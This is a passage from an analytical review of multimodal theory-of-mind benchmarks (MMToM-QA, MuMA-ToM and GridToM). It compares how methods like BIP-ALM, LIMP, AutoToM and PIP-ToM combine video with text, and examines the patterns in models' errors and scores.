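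Emily could see the glass, unlike Maria, who was upstairs when Tom moved her keys. An error about whether the glass was there is therefore also an error about what Emily knew.

Suppose, for illustration, that a person who wants a wine glass and can see one walks past it 10% of the time, and that in every other case the person walks on 90% of the time. If the two goals were equally likely beforehand, Emily's behaviour gives odds of 90 to 10 in favour of the cupcake, or a probability of 90%. If a single false sentence removes the glass from the merged state, the odds become 90 to 90, and the probability of the cupcake, which is the correct answer, falls to 50%.

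### Weighing the sources by reliability

A method could estimate the probability that the glass was there instead of deleting one of the predicates. Suppose the vision software is right 80% of the time about whether there is a glass on a table, and descriptions are right 95% of the time. The video then favours a glass by 80 to 20, or 4 to 1, and the description favours an empty table by 95 to 5, or 19 to 1. If the two sources make mistakes independently, and a glass and an empty table were equally likely to begin with, the combined odds of a glass are 4 to 19, a probability of about 17%.

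The method could then allow for both possibilities when interpreting Emily's behaviour. If she wanted a wine glass, the probability that she would walk on is 0.17 × 0.1 + 0.83 × 0.9, or about 0.76. If she wanted a cupcake, that probability is 0.9. The probability that she wanted a cupcake is therefore about 54%. The next table repeats the calculation for vision software that is right 98% of the time and descriptions that are right 90% of the time, and adds the two extreme rules for comparison.

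| Treatment of the conflict | Probability that the glass was there | Probability that Emily wants the cupcake |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the text, delete the video's predicate | 0% | 50% |
| Weighted: video right 80%, text right 95% | 17% | 54% |
| Weighted: video right 98%, text right 90% | 84% | 80% |
| Keep the video, delete the text's predicate | 100% | 90% |

When the text is much more reliable than the video, always keeping the text gives nearly the same result as weighting the two sources. The rule works poorly when the vision software is the better source, because it discards good evidence and the merged state does not record that the sources disagreed.

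Reliability weighting requires someone to measure how reliable each source is, and a single figure for each would be crude. A video is good evidence of where Emily walked, but usually no evidence of what is in a closed cabinet. The calculation also assumes that the sources make mistakes independently. If a captioning model had written the description from the same video, a glass too small for the model to notice might be missing from both sources, and their agreement would be weak evidence that there was no glass.

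### What the video added

BIP-ALM with LLaMA 2 did best in the combined condition. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Condition | Belief | Goal | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined | 80.3 | 73.3 | 76.7 |
| Text-only | 82.3 | 58.7 | 70.5 |
| Video-only | 64.0 | 58.3 | 61.2 |

Adding the video to the text raised the overall score by 6.2 points, all of it on questions about goals. On questions about beliefs, the method scored two points lower with both sources than with the text alone, though a difference that small on 300 questions could be chance. With GPT-J in place of LLaMA 2, the belief score was 81.7% with or without the video.

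The video didn't help even with long-term belief tracking, where people had clearly benefited from it. BIP-ALM with LLaMA 2 scored 90% on these questions from the text alone and 85% with both sources. This may be because both hypotheses in a belief question have the same goal, which makes the formula's ratio for earlier actions exactly 1. Charles's walk past the fridge can therefore affect the answer only through the state and the estimated belief at the moment he heads for the dishwasher, and the text already includes where he is heading.

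Fine-tuning made a bigger difference than the video. Without fine-tuning, the LLaMA 2 version scored 59.7% in the combined condition, 17 points lower. Since the training videos came from the same simulator, the language model may have learned some habits of the program that controlled the simulated people. But the method did about as well on the smaller test set, in which real people controlled them in apartments that were new to it. It scored 77.0% with both sources, 67.9% with text alone and 63.1% with video alone. The combined and video-only scores depend on the simulator's perfect labels and poses, so a version that had to recognise objects and people would probably score lower.

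### AutoToM and later methods

BIP-ALM uses a set of mental states, and ways of representing them, that were chosen in advance. AutoToM, by Zhang and colleagues, chooses these automatically for each question. GPT-4o proposes possible values for what the person saw, believed and wanted, and estimates the probabilities needed for the calculation, without fine-tuning. AutoToM starts with a simple model of only the latest step. If the answer is too uncertain, it adds another mental state or goes back one more step.

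It makes this decision with a utility score:

$$
U = -H - \alpha |M|
$$

*H* is the entropy of the answer, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 when one option is certain and 0.693 when two options are equally likely. |*M*| is the number of mental variables in the model, and α, set at 0.02, is a small penalty for each one. AutoToM stops when *U* reaches −0.693. For a question with two options and a model with three mental variables, one option must be about 67% likely. BIP-ALM's answer about Elizabeth, at 65%, would be just below that threshold, so AutoToM would look for more evidence.

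In one worked example, Mark is about to open a microwave after a long search, and the question is whether he thinks there is a salmon in it. AutoToM considers only the last of the 23 recorded steps and gives a 99.8% probability that he does, since he would have little reason to open the microwave otherwise.

Most of the benchmark's questions seem to depend mainly on the latest step. A version of AutoToM that could use only that step scored 74.3%, against 75.5% for the full method. A version that always used every step scored 76.5% and needed about four times as much text per question. So what a person walked past earlier in the video can only have had a small effect on the scores.

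For these questions, AutoToM uses BIP-ALM's fusion procedure, so it inherits the text-priority rule. If that rule had deleted Emily's wine glass, later reasoning could not have restored it. AutoToM's improvements are in the inference after fusion. The first version scored slightly lower than the fine-tuned BIP-ALM and did much better on beliefs (88.7%) than on goals (62.3%). When the researchers specified the mental states by hand, it scored 79.8%.

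Yi and colleagues list BIP-ALM at 56.2%, beside AutoToM's later score of 83.0%. Their BIP-ALM figure is about 20 points below the original result but close to what the method scored without fine-tuning, so the two BIP-ALM figures may describe different versions. AutoToM's lead over the fine-tuned version is smaller.

Other researchers have changed how the language model estimates the likelihood of an action. In the planner by Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, small models trained on this kind of task adjust the estimates of a much larger one, which has up to 405 billion parameters and contributes general knowledge. The planner's combined score is 4.6 points above BIP-ALM's. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) describes a method called LAIP and tests it on the 300 goal questions. LAIP was more accurate overall than the other text-based methods,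 including BIP-ALM, especially when the person opened a container and closed it again.

A more recent method drops both the probabilities and the video. *UserHarness* (Qian, Liu and Ji, 2026) reconstructs step by step what a person could observe, what they would then believe and what they would do. The program rejects any answer that is inconsistent with this record. Qian and colleagues ran all their benchmarks in text-only form, so the method reached its 98.5% on MMToM-QA, as listed by Wizwand, without the videos. GPT-5.4 scored 48.7% from the text when they prompted it directly, so the program's structure makes a large difference.

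Because a program can score 98.5% from the text alone, a high overall score on MMToM-QA is no longer evidence that a system has combined the video with the text. The description never states that Charles walked past the fridge, so the program must be using something else in the text to answer questions that depend on such details, perhaps the shortcut based on the last container in the list of actions.

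## MuMA-ToM and LIMP: text and video that each show part of the event

Shi, Ye and colleagues (2025) designed the *MuMA-ToM* benchmark (multi-modal multi-agent theory of mind) to remove the overlap between text and video found in MMToM-QA. The text covers one part of each event and the video covers the rest, with no inventory of the apartment. Chen and colleagues identify this separation as the difference between the two benchmarks, and note that MuMA-ToM's scenes are limited to two people and three social goals.

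### How the benchmark divides an event

MuMA-ToM has 225 interactions between two simulated people and 900 questions. Each question has three options, so guessing scores about 33%. The researchers generated the interactions in VirtualHome, the simulator also used for MMToM-QA. The videos average about 36 seconds.

In 150 of the interactions, one person asks where an object is and the other answers. The text contains their conversation, and the video shows what they do. In the other 75, nobody speaks. The text describes either the first or second half of the event, and the video shows the other half. For example, the text might describe David putting a book on a desk, while the video shows Sarah moving it to a coffee table.

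Each simulated person starts with a belief about where things are, which may be wrong, and a social goal of helping the other person, hindering them or acting independently. When asked where something is, a helpful person says where they think it is, and a hindering person gives an answer that contradicts their own belief. If their belief is false, a helpful person can therefore send someone to an empty cabinet, and a hindering person can accidentally send them to the right one.

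Several combinations of belief and goal can explain the same behaviour, so each question asks about one mental state and supplies assumptions about the others. There are 300 questions of each type:

- Belief: where a person thought the object was when they answered.
- Social goal: whether a person was trying to help, trying to hinder or indifferent.
- Belief of goal: what one person thought the other wanted.

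The text and video are not fully separate. Shi and colleagues overlaid the conversations on the videos as captions, so a model that received only the video could still read what people said. They also tested models only on text and video together, so the scores don't measure how much each source contributed.

### Which questions need both sources

In one published example, John asks Mary where the beer is, and she says she found one on the coffee table in the living room. The video shows John going to the coffee table and finding a beer. The task is to pick the belief Mary is least likely to have had, assuming she has been trying to hinder John. The options are that there was beer on the coffee table, in a kitchen cabinet or in the fridge, and the right answer is the coffee table.

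Without the captions, the video would show John collecting a beer, but not that Mary had sent him. The conversation alone doesn't show whether the beer was where she sent him. We need both to work out that Mary wanted to mislead John but sent him to the right place by mistake, because she wrongly thought the beer was elsewhere.

The video shows whether Mary's belief was false, but the correct answer doesn't depend on that. If she wants to hinder John, she won't send him where she thinks the beer is, so the coffee table is the least likely option whether or not he finds a beer there.

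This probably applies to most of the belief questions. A person who is trying to help names the place where they most likely think the object is, and a person who is trying to hinder names the place where they least likely think it is. Nothing distinguishes the other two places, so a question with a single clear answer should ask for the most likely place when the person is helping and the least likely when they are hindering. In both cases, a model could answer correctly by choosing the place named in the conversation.

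The magazine question is a better test. Kevin asks Jessica where the magazine might be, and she says she found one in the bedroom cabinet. In the video, Kevin searches the cabinet and finds no magazine. Assuming Jessica knows what is in the cabinet, she was trying to hinder him. If he had found one, the same conversation would have been an attempt to help. A model needs the conversation to know what Jessica told him and the video to know whether it was true.

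Someone who read only the conversation could rule out indifference and guess between helping and hindering. Since the researchers balanced the two, that reader would score about 50% on the social-goal questions, which is a more useful baseline than the 33% from random guessing.

For the event with David's book, the options describe what Sarah was thinking when she moved it to the coffee table:

- She believed David had already put it where he wanted it, and moved it to help him.
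- She believed he wanted it on the coffee table, and moved it there to hinder him.
- She believed he wanted it on the coffee table, and moved it there to help him.

Only the last makes sense, because moving a book away from where David wants it doesn't help him and moving it to where he wants it doesn't hinder him. A careful reader could therefore answer this question without the text or the video. Of the three examples, only the magazine question clearly requires both sources.

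### Results for models from 2024

For the human baseline, 18 people answered a sample of 90 questions, and each question received three responses. Shi and colleagues tested the latest model versions available when they submitted the paper in 2024. Gemini 1.5 Pro received whole videos, while GPT-4o received one frame about every two seconds. LIMP is the researchers' own method. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

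| System | Belief | Social goal | Belief of goal | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9 | 94.4 | 87.1 | 93.5 |
| LIMP | 93.4 | 67.7 | 68.7 | 76.6 |
| BIP-ALM | 41.2 | 34.1 | 30.6 | 33.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78.9 | 43.9 | 46.9 | 56.4 |
| GPT-4o | 67.9 | 39.6 | 44.4 | 50.6 |
| Llava 1.6 34B | 93.6 | 37.2 | 27.5 | 52.8 |
| VideoLlama 2 7B | 70.1 | 45.6 | 37.7 | 51.1 |

Llava's 93.6% on belief questions probably doesn't reflect theory of mind, because the model did little better than chance on social goals and worse than chance on beliefs about goals. A model that chose the place named in the conversation would get a similar belief score. On social goals, the eight vision-language models scored between 33.0% and 45.6%, lower than someone would score by ignoring the video and guessing between helping and hindering.

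BIP-ALM performed at chance even with the simulator's object labels and a written description of the full event. It represents one person's beliefs and goals and cannot represent a wish to hinder someone else.

Most of the other models also struggled consistently with belief questions about people who were trying to hinder someone, though they could answer such questions about people who were trying to help. In one case, Jessica directs Michael to a fridge that she knows contains no beer. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged it most likely that she was helping, because she gave him a location when he asked and didn't stop him going to the kitchen.

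The researchers tried two common remedies, and both lowered scores. When they asked GPT-4o to reason step by step, its score fell from 50.6% to 45.2%. When they fine-tuned VideoLlama 2 to describe the actions in the benchmark's training videos, its score fell from 51.1% to 37.3%.

### The carrot that Michael didn't find

Another of Gemini 1.5 Pro's errors involved the video. Michael is looking for a carrot, and Mary sends him to the microwave, which doesn't contain one. The question's premise is that Mary knows what is in the microwave, so she must have been trying to hinder him. Gemini answered that she was trying to help. Its explanation treated her direct reply as a sign of cooperation and said that the video didn't show Michael's further search.

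Shi and colleagues attribute the error to Gemini's failure to identify the carrot in the video, which left it unable to check whether Michael had found one. This kind of check is difficult because it requires establishing that something is absent. A model that can't recognise something as small as a carrot may be unable to distinguish a successful search from a failed one.

The text in this case is accurate, but it reports a false statement by Mary. A model can therefore go wrong by treating a quoted statement as a fact about the scene. The text also omits the result of the search, so Gemini could learn only from the video that her statement was false.

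### How LIMP fills in what the vision model could not name

LIMP stands for Language model-based Inverse Multi-agent Planning. It converts the video to text before combining the sources, as follows:

1. Gemini 1.5 Pro watches the video and lists each person's actions in order. If it can't identify an object, its instructions are to write that the person grabbed "some object" and not to guess.
2. GPT-4o extracts each person's actions and statements from the text.
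3. GPT-4o rewrites the actions from the video in a standard form, such as walking somewhere or grabbing something, and uses the text to fill in the names of objects.
4. GPT-4o works out where things were at the start. If Alice grabbed a carrot from the fridge, the carrot must have been in the fridge.

In one example, Gemini describes a person's action only as grabbing some object, because the person's hand or body hides the object. The text indicates that the object is probably juice, so GPT-4o changes the action to grabbing juice. People watching these videos often can't see the object either, and they make a similar inference.

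The reconstructed starting state contains only objects that people handled or mentioned, so it gives the model much less irrelevant information than a full inventory would. However, the state is only as accurate as the list of actions it was reconstructed from.

Filling in missing details from the text raised the accuracy of LIMP's extracted actions from 54.4% to 86.6%, measured by how close they were in meaning to the true actions. Even at 86.6% accuracy, if a video had five actions and errors were independent, LIMP would get all five right only about 49% of the time (0.866⁵), compared with about 5% without the text.

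The benchmark's design makes this kind of completion unusually safe. In the interactions without conversation, both people are trying to move the same object, and the apartment contains only one object of that type. In the interactions with conversation, the person who asks about an object then goes to look for it. An unidentified object in someone's hand is therefore very likely the one the text mentions. The inference would be less safe in a real kitchen, where someone who had asked about the juice might pick up a glass first.

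Under LIMP's published instructions, GPT-4o must not only fill gaps but also replace any object in the actions with the one in the accompanying text. If Gemini correctly reported that Michael picked up an apple while looking for wine, GPT-4o could change the apple to wine. Shi and colleagues don't report such a case, but the effect would resemble BIP-ALM's rule of keeping the text when the sources disagree.

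Once LIMP has a combined record, GPT-4o writes out the belief, social goal and belief about the other person's goal that go with each answer option. LIMP then uses inverse planning to find the option that best explains the person's actions and statements. Suppose someone puts a potato in the fridge and then tells another person it is there. GPT-4o judges that a speaker trying to hinder the other person would be unlikely to say this, so the statement counts against the option that the speaker is hindering. Shi and colleagues argue that language models are better at predicting what a hindering person would say than at recognising from a conversation that someone is hindering.

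### The wine that was never in the cabinet

Although LIMP can fill in an object that Gemini couldn't identify, it can't remove an action that Gemini reported by mistake. In one published failure, Sarah tells Michael that the wine is in the bathroom cabinet. Michael doesn't take any wine from it, but Gemini reports that he does. The question asks which social goal is least likely if Sarah knows what is in the cabinet.

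| | What happened | LIMP's version |
|---|---|---|
| Sarah's statement | The wine is in the bathroom cabinet | The wine is in the bathroom cabinet |
| Michael's search | He doesn't find the wine | He grabs the wine |
| Contents of the cabinet at the start | No wine | Wine |
| What Sarah believes, given that she knows the contents | There is no wine in the cabinet | There is wine in the cabinet |
| Sarah's social goal | To hinder | To help |
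| Least likely social goal | To help | To hinder |

A single invented action therefore reverses LIMP's inference about what Sarah believed, and with it the inference about what she was trying to do. LIMP infers the starting state from what people grabbed, so the false grab leads it to conclude that there was wine in the cabinet. The inverse planning then works properly, but it uses the wrong starting state.

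The text can't correct this error because it contains only the conversation. Sarah's lie makes the error look more plausible, since she said the wine was there and Michael then appears to have found it. A written list of what was in the bathroom cabinet, like the lists in MMToM-QA, could have exposed the error.

An unnamed object is also easier to handle than an invented grab, because the phrase "some object" shows that information is missing. An invented grab looks just like a real one in the list, and LIMP never goes back to the video to check it. Shi and colleagues describe a similar case in which a person only opens and closes a fridge, but the vision model's description has them taking something out.

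### Separating errors of seeing from errors of reasoning

The researchers gave GPT-4o the true actions from the simulator to find out how much of its difficulty came from the video. They also ran LIMP without inverse planning.

| System | All questions |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o with video frames | 50.6 |
| GPT-4o with the true actions | 53.2 |
| LIMP without inverse planning | 55.3 |
| LIMP | 76.6 |

Giving GPT-4o the correct actions improved its score by only 2.6 points, which could be random variation, whereas inverse planning added 21.3 points to LIMP's score. This is good evidence that GPT-4o's main problem was interpreting what people did, at least with these prompts. LIMP also depended on the quality of its language model. When Llama 3.1 8B replaced GPT-4o in the inverse planning, LIMP scored 33.0%, which is chance level. Shi and colleagues found that the smaller model could not handle the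 concept of hindering.

Seeing the events correctly still matters. Noticing that Michael found no carrot would help a model much more if it understood that people can hinder each other. A model that assumes anyone who answers a question is being helpful will misjudge Mary even if it notices this. The wine case shows that visual errors led LIMP to wrong answers, but MuMA-ToM reports no score for LIMP with the true actions, so we can't tell how much of its 17-point gap to human performance came from such errors.

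Later experiments also suggest that 53.2% is a poor estimate of how well GPT-4o can reason about these scenes. When Zhang and colleagues gave it the fused text from LIMP's method, it scored 63.6%. That text should contain more errors than the true actions, so the prompt, the format or the version of GPT-4o probably made a difference. When Yi and colleagues gave it written narratives and asked it to reason step by step, it scored only 41.8%. GPT-4o received the events as text in all three experiments, so differences in visual input can't explain why its scores varied by more than 20 points.

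PDDL-MIND, the program that Yi and colleagues built to track events, made a much larger difference. GPT-4o scored 79.6% when it first translated the events into formal notation, and 88.8% when it also had the program's checked record. As on MMToM-QA, many of GPT-4o's errors seem to have come from losing track of events. Yi and colleagues inspected 40 of the remaining errors, half from MuMA-ToM and half from MMToM-QA. The record was wrong or incomplete in 13 cases, and GPT-4o reasoned badly from a correct record in the other 27.

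### Newer models

By 2026, the best general-purpose model tested on MuMA-ToM had closed most of the gap, at least when it worked from text. *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?* (Liao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for several newer models and for its own method, PIP-ToM. The next table combines these scores with those from Yi and colleagues.

| System | Belief | Social goal | Belief of goal | All questions |
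|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 65.3 | 53.3 | 26.3 | 48.3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 51.0 | 46.3 | 46.0 | 47.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, step by step | 66.7 | 44.4 | 64.0 | 58.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 89.7 | 84.7 | 82.0 | 85.4 |
| AutoToM with GPT-4o | 88.3 | 77.0 | 79.0 | 81.4 |
| PDDL-MIND with GPT-4o | 88.7 | 92.0 | 83.3 | 88.8 |
| PIP-ToM with GPT-4o | 96.7 | 84.3 | 96.7 | 92.6 |
| PIP-ToM with GPT-5.4 | 98.0 | 89.0 | 96.7 | 94.6 |

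GPT-5.4 scored 84.7% on social goals, far above the 50% a model could get from the conversation alone, so it must have used information about how the searches turned out. The two small open-weight models did no better overall than the models from 2024.

PIP-ToM keeps a separate record of what each person saw, heard and did, and labels statements as statements. Mary's claim about the carrot would enter the record as something she said, not as a fact about the microwave. PIP-ToM then selects the evidence relevant to the question. For example, to judge Mary's social goal, it would use what she knew, what she said and how her words were likely to affect Michael. When Liao and colleagues removed this selection step, the GPT-4o version's score on social goals fell from 84.3% to 67.7%. Removing the separate records had a smaller effect, lowering the overall score from 92.6% to 89.5%.

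PIP-ToM with GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher overall than the people in the original experiment, although people did better on social goals. However, PIP-ToM's input was fused text rather than the videos themselves. This was the same text AutoToM used, and LIMP's procedure had produced it by combining the two sources. GPT-4o's score without PIP-ToM exactly matches the one Zhang and colleagues obtained from fused text, so the other general-purpose models in the comparison may also have received text.

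Researchers can also test models on MuMA-ToM without the videos. The dataset files listed on the benchmark's code page, SCAI-JHU's *MuMA-ToM*, include written descriptions of the full events, including the true actions. Qian and colleagues tested models on a text-only version of the benchmark, where GPT-5.4 scored 75.7% and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.8%. Their text probably included events from the videos, because their method uses the result of each search to decide whether someone was helping or hindering.

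On the same text-only version, a set of hand-written rules scored 93.7% without a language model. Qian and colleagues refined the rules by looking at the test questions, though not the answers, so the rules may exploit regularities in the wording. A fairly simple program can therefore match human accuracy on the benchmark when it is given a written account of what happens in the videos. The harder part for a vision-language model may be recognizing what happens, such as noticing that Michael never took any wine from the cabinet.

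## GridToM: how adding text changes the errors

A model can get a belief question about the apartment videos in MMToM-QA and MuMA-ToM wrong just because it fails to recognise a carrot. Li and colleagues removed much of this difficulty in GridToM, a dataset of videos in which two coloured triangles move between three coloured rooms on a flat map. Every story has two versions, one with a door open and one with it closed, which changes what one of the triangles can see and therefore what it believes.

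### One door, two stories

In the published example, a white agent walks from the corridor into the red room and closes the door while a yellow agent watches. The yellow agent then goes into the green room. The white agent comes out, walks into the purple room and closes its door. The question is whether the yellow agent believes the white agent should be in the red room or the purple room at the end of the video.

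In the true-belief version, the yellow agent leaves the green door open and can see the white agent move, so the answer is purple. In the false-belief version, the yellow agent closes the door and misses the move, so the answer is red. This is the Sally-Anne test with the white agent in place of the chocolate and a closed door in place of Sally's absence.

Li and colleagues drew 27 maps and combined each with two starting positions, two orientations and six orders of visiting the rooms. This gave 648 stories, each in two versions, for a total of 1,296 videos with descriptions. They tested models on 500 of the 648 pairs and kept the rest for training and checking classifiers on the models' internal activations. A full video has about 40 frames, but the models received only seven: four key frames and three in between.

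The description narrates the whole event and explains how the door affects what the yellow agent can see. In the true-belief version, the agent does not close the green door and therefore "can see everything happening outside the green room". In the false-belief version, it closes the door and cannot see anything outside. The description mostly repeats the video and never contradicts it, but it adds the rule, which the video cannot show, that an agent in a room with an open door sees everything outside it.

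### Scores on true beliefs, false beliefs and both

Twelve people and a range of models from 2024 and early 2025 answered the questions. Each cell in the table gives three percentages: correct answers on true-belief stories, correct answers on false-belief stories, and pairs with both answers correct. A dash means Li and colleagues reported no score.

| | Video and text | Text only | Video only |
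|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99.9 / 99.9 / 99.8 | 98.0 / 98.1 / 96.6 | 84.6 / 99.8 / 84.6 |
| GPT-4o | 6.2 / 100 / 6.2 | 14.2 / 100 / 14.2 | 69.6 / 30.4 / 5.6 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 26.6 / 97.0 / 23.6 | 48.6 / 66.2 / 14.8 | 52.2 / 48.6 / 5.2 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 53.2 / 42.8 / 0.8 | 40.8 / 56.4 / 0.0 | 50.8 / 48.2 / 0.4 |
| Doubao-1.5-vision-pro | 16.8 / 100 / 16.8 | – | 46.6 / 55.8 / 7.2 |
| DeepSeek-VL2-small | 68.4 / 43.8 / 13.4 | – | 55.6 / 44.0 / 2.8 |
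| Doubao-1.5-Pro | – | 100 / 100 / 100 | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | – | 84.4 / 100 / 84.4 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | – | 0.0 / 100 / 0.0 | – |
| Mistral 7B | – | 77.8 / 47.6 / 25.4 | – |

Llama 3.3 named the room where the white agent went first in every story, whether the door was open or closed. It was therefore right on all the false-belief stories but none of the true-belief ones, so its paired score is 0%. The average of the two separate scores is much less informative, because always naming the first room, always naming the last room and tossing a coin all give 50%.

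Guessing at random on each story would get both right in 25% of pairs (0.5 × 0.5). Most of the vision-language models scored below that. Their two answers in a pair were not independent, so the low scores don't show that they understood the stories less than random guessing would imply. The correct answers to the two stories are opposite, so a model that gives the same answer twice always gets exactly one right.

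A paired score near 25% doesn't necessarily mean a model is guessing either. Mistral scored 25.4%, about what guessing would produce, but a guesser would also get both stories wrong in about a quarter of pairs, and Mistral never did. Its separate scores on the two stories add up to 125.4%, and subtracting the 25.4% of pairs where it got both right shows that it got at least one right in every pair. Whenever it changed its answer between the two stories, both answers were correct.

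### GPT-4o's answers, pair by pair

With the video alone, GPT-4o got both stories right in 5.6% of pairs. Subtracting those pairs from its separate true-belief and false-belief scores, as before, leaves 64.0% of pairs in which only the true-belief answer was right and 24.8% in which only the false-belief answer was right. In total, it got exactly one answer right in 88.8% of pairs.

Both stories in a pair offer the same two rooms, so if GPT-4o always chose one of the options, it named the same room twice in those pairs. The table shows this calculation for all three conditions. The "first room" is the white agent's first hiding place, and the "last room" is its final one.

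| GPT-4o's answers to a pair | Video only | Text only | Video and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| First room both times | 24.8% | 85.8% | 93.8% |
| Last room both times | 64.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Different rooms, both right | 5.6% | 14.2% | 6.2% |
| Different rooms, both wrong | 5.6% | 0% | 0% |

With the video alone, GPT-4o changed its answer in 11.2% of pairs, and those changes were wrong as often as they were right. So its answers give no evidence that it used the door. It tended to choose the room where the white agent ended up, which produced both its 69.6% on true-belief stories and its 30.4% on false-belief stories.

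Adding the description barely changed GPT-4o's paired score, which went from 28 of 500 pairs to 31, but it changed the errors almost completely. The model stopped favouring the last room and named the first room in nearly every story. Average accuracy rose from 50.0% to 53.1%, so an experimenter who looked only at that figure could easily conclude that the text had made little difference.

The text helped a little. With both the frames and the text, GPT-4o changed its answer in 31 pairs and was right every time, which would be practically impossible by luck. With the text alone, it got 71 pairs right, so adding seven frames to a sufficient description hurt its performance somewhat.

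Two other models shifted in the same direction when they received text with the video. Doubao's vision model rose from 55.8% to 100% on false beliefs and fell from 46.6% to 16.8% on true ones, and Qwen2-VL-7B showed a similar change. DeepSeek-VL2-small's true-belief score rose instead, while its false-belief score stayed the same. LLaVA-NeXT-Video gave the same answer to both stories in nearly every pair, with or without text.

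On MMToM-QA, GPT-4V had the opposite imbalance between true and false beliefs, but the models and the descriptions were both different. GridToM's descriptions are stories about who went where and who could see it, which makes them much closer to a written Sally-Anne test than MMToM-QA's inventories are.

### Is the description clear enough?

The text in GridToM states that the door stays open and that the yellow agent can therefore see everything outside. It mentions the open door again when the white agent moves. Doubt about what the yellow agent can see is therefore unlikely to explain why a model misses the true belief.

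The text is slightly ambiguous in one place, because the yellow agent "sees" the white agent enter the red room but only "can see" what happens during the later move. A very literal reader could imagine that the yellow agent was looking the other way during that move. People didn't read it that way, since they answered 98.0% of true-belief questions correctly from the text alone, and Doubao-1.5-Pro answered all of them correctly.

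The video is less clear without the text. Li and colleagues told people beforehand that closed doors block an agent's view, but people still missed 15.4% of the true-belief questions. The researchers think some were misled because the rule defies physical intuition, since nobody standing in a real room can see the whole corridor and every other doorway. Someone who doubts that the yellow agent saw the move could reasonably answer "red". Such doubt can explain a modest drop in accuracy, but not GPT-4o's video-only answers, which were mostly "purple" even when the door was closed.

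### Did the models notice the open door?

With the video alone, the models probably can't tell the two stories in a pair apart. The only difference between the stories can be one door, and each square of the map is only 42 pixels wide. None of the five vision-language models was much better than GPT-4o at changing its answer in the right direction. The best, Doubao's vision model, got both stories right in 7.2% of pairs and both wrong in 4.8%, a difference that could be due to chance.

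Li and colleagues also asked simple questions about the scene, such as how many agents there were, what colours they were and which room each one entered. GPT-4o answered 75.9% correctly and Doubao's vision model 76.0%, compared with 99.9% for people, so both models often misread even these sparse scenes. DeepSeek-VL2-small scored 5.9%, mainly because 89.9% of its responses were invalid. But none of the questions asked about the most important fact, whether the green door was open.

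GPT-4o got 85.8% of the true-belief stories wrong when it had only the description, even though it was stated in the description that the door was open and that the yellow agent could see everything. So failing to notice the open door can't explain the errors GPT-4o made with text.

### A learned false-belief story

Li and colleagues suggest that the models relied too much on patterns learned from false-belief tasks. Written versions of the Sally-Anne test are common, and the answer is nearly always the object's first location. A story in which one character watches another hide, goes elsewhere and then isn't present for a move closely resembles these tests. A model that has learned to answer such stories with the first location would score 0% on true beliefs and 100% on false ones, as Llama 3.3 did.

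Older experiments found similar errors. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) describes an example by the psychologist Tomer Ullman in which a bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate". The bag is transparent, and the story says that Sam can see what is inside, but the model answered that she believed it held chocolate. As in GridToM, the text explicitly said that the character could see, and the model gave the answer that would have been right if she couldn't.

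The review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports the rival explanation that many errors on altered stories of this kind come from a model's weak grasp of how the world works, not from a failure to represent beliefs. For example, a model may not work out that people can see the popcorn through transparent plastic. This explanation is less convincing for GridToM, because the model can read in the description what the open door allows the yellow agent to see and doesn't have to work it out.

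One of Li and colleagues' arguments for their explanation is weak. GPT-4o's true-belief score rose from 6.2% to 69.6% with the video alone, which they take as a sign that the text was interfering with spatial information. But its false-belief score fell by about as much, because GPT-4o had switched from one default answer to another.

The learned pattern also can't be a fixed habit of GPT-4o. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, reprint scores from an earlier experiment on ParaphrasedToMi, a reworded version of the ToMi stories. GPT-4o scored 80.5% on true beliefs and 38.5% on false ones, so it favored the true-belief answer there. Something in the wording or format of GridToM's descriptions must prompt the false-belief answer. Their frequent mentions of doors and of who can see what may be responsible, but nobody has shown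 this.

The order of the options is another possible cause. Both stories in the published example list the red room first, and red is also the first room the white agent enters. If the whole test followed that order, a model that tended to pick the first option would appear to have learned a false-belief pattern. Option order couldn't be the whole explanation for GPT-4o, which named the last room in most pairs when it had only the video. An experimenter could rule it out by shuffling the options.

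It would help more to ask GPT-4o directly whether the yellow agent saw the white agent leave the red room. If it answered yes and still chose red, it would have registered the open door but failed to use it in working out the yellow agent's belief. If it answered no, the false-belief pattern would already have distorted its reading of the story.

### The two Doubao models

ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Pro got every pair right from the text, while Doubao-1.5-vision-pro, with the same descriptions and seven frames, got 16.8% right. These are different models, and Li and colleagues report no text-only score for the vision model, so their results don't show whether the frames caused the difference. The vision model might have failed from the text alone, as GPT-4o did.

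Only GPT-4o, Qwen2-VL-7B and LLaVA-NeXT-Video appear in all three conditions. Adding video to the text lowered GPT-4o's paired score from 14.2% to 6.2%, raised Qwen2-VL-7B's from 14.8% to 23.6%, and left LLaVA-NeXT-Video's close to zero.

Doubao-1.5-Pro's result shows that a model of that period could answer from the description without falling into the false-belief pattern, but it is weaker evidence that the model reasons about beliefs. If the descriptions all follow the published wording, a program could get every pair right by naming the last room when the description contains "can see everything" and the first room when it contains "cannot see anything".

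The second-order questions are harder to answer with such a rule. They ask which room the white agent believes the yellow agent thinks it is in. In some stories, the yellow agent opens or closes its door just after the white agent looked at it, so the white agent is wrong about what the yellow agent saw. Doubao-1.5-Pro's paired score fell to 50.9% on these questions, and GPT-4o scored 39.9% from text alone and 5.3% from video and text together. People scored 99.8% with both.

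In GridToM's published second-order examples, the answers to the two true-belief questions appear to be swapped. The white agent sees the green door open, so it should believe that the yellow agent knows about the purple room, but the printed answer is red. People's near-perfect scores suggest that the mistake is only in the printed examples and didn't affect the scoring.

### Do newer models make the same mistake?

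GridToM results for models newer than those in the original paper are hard to find. The same research group tested Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL on first-person videos instead (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Video-Only ToM*). Liao and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on MMToM-QA, MuMA-ToM and a text benchmark, but not on GridToM. So the 6.2% applies to GPT-4o, and quoting it as the ability of current models would be a mistake.

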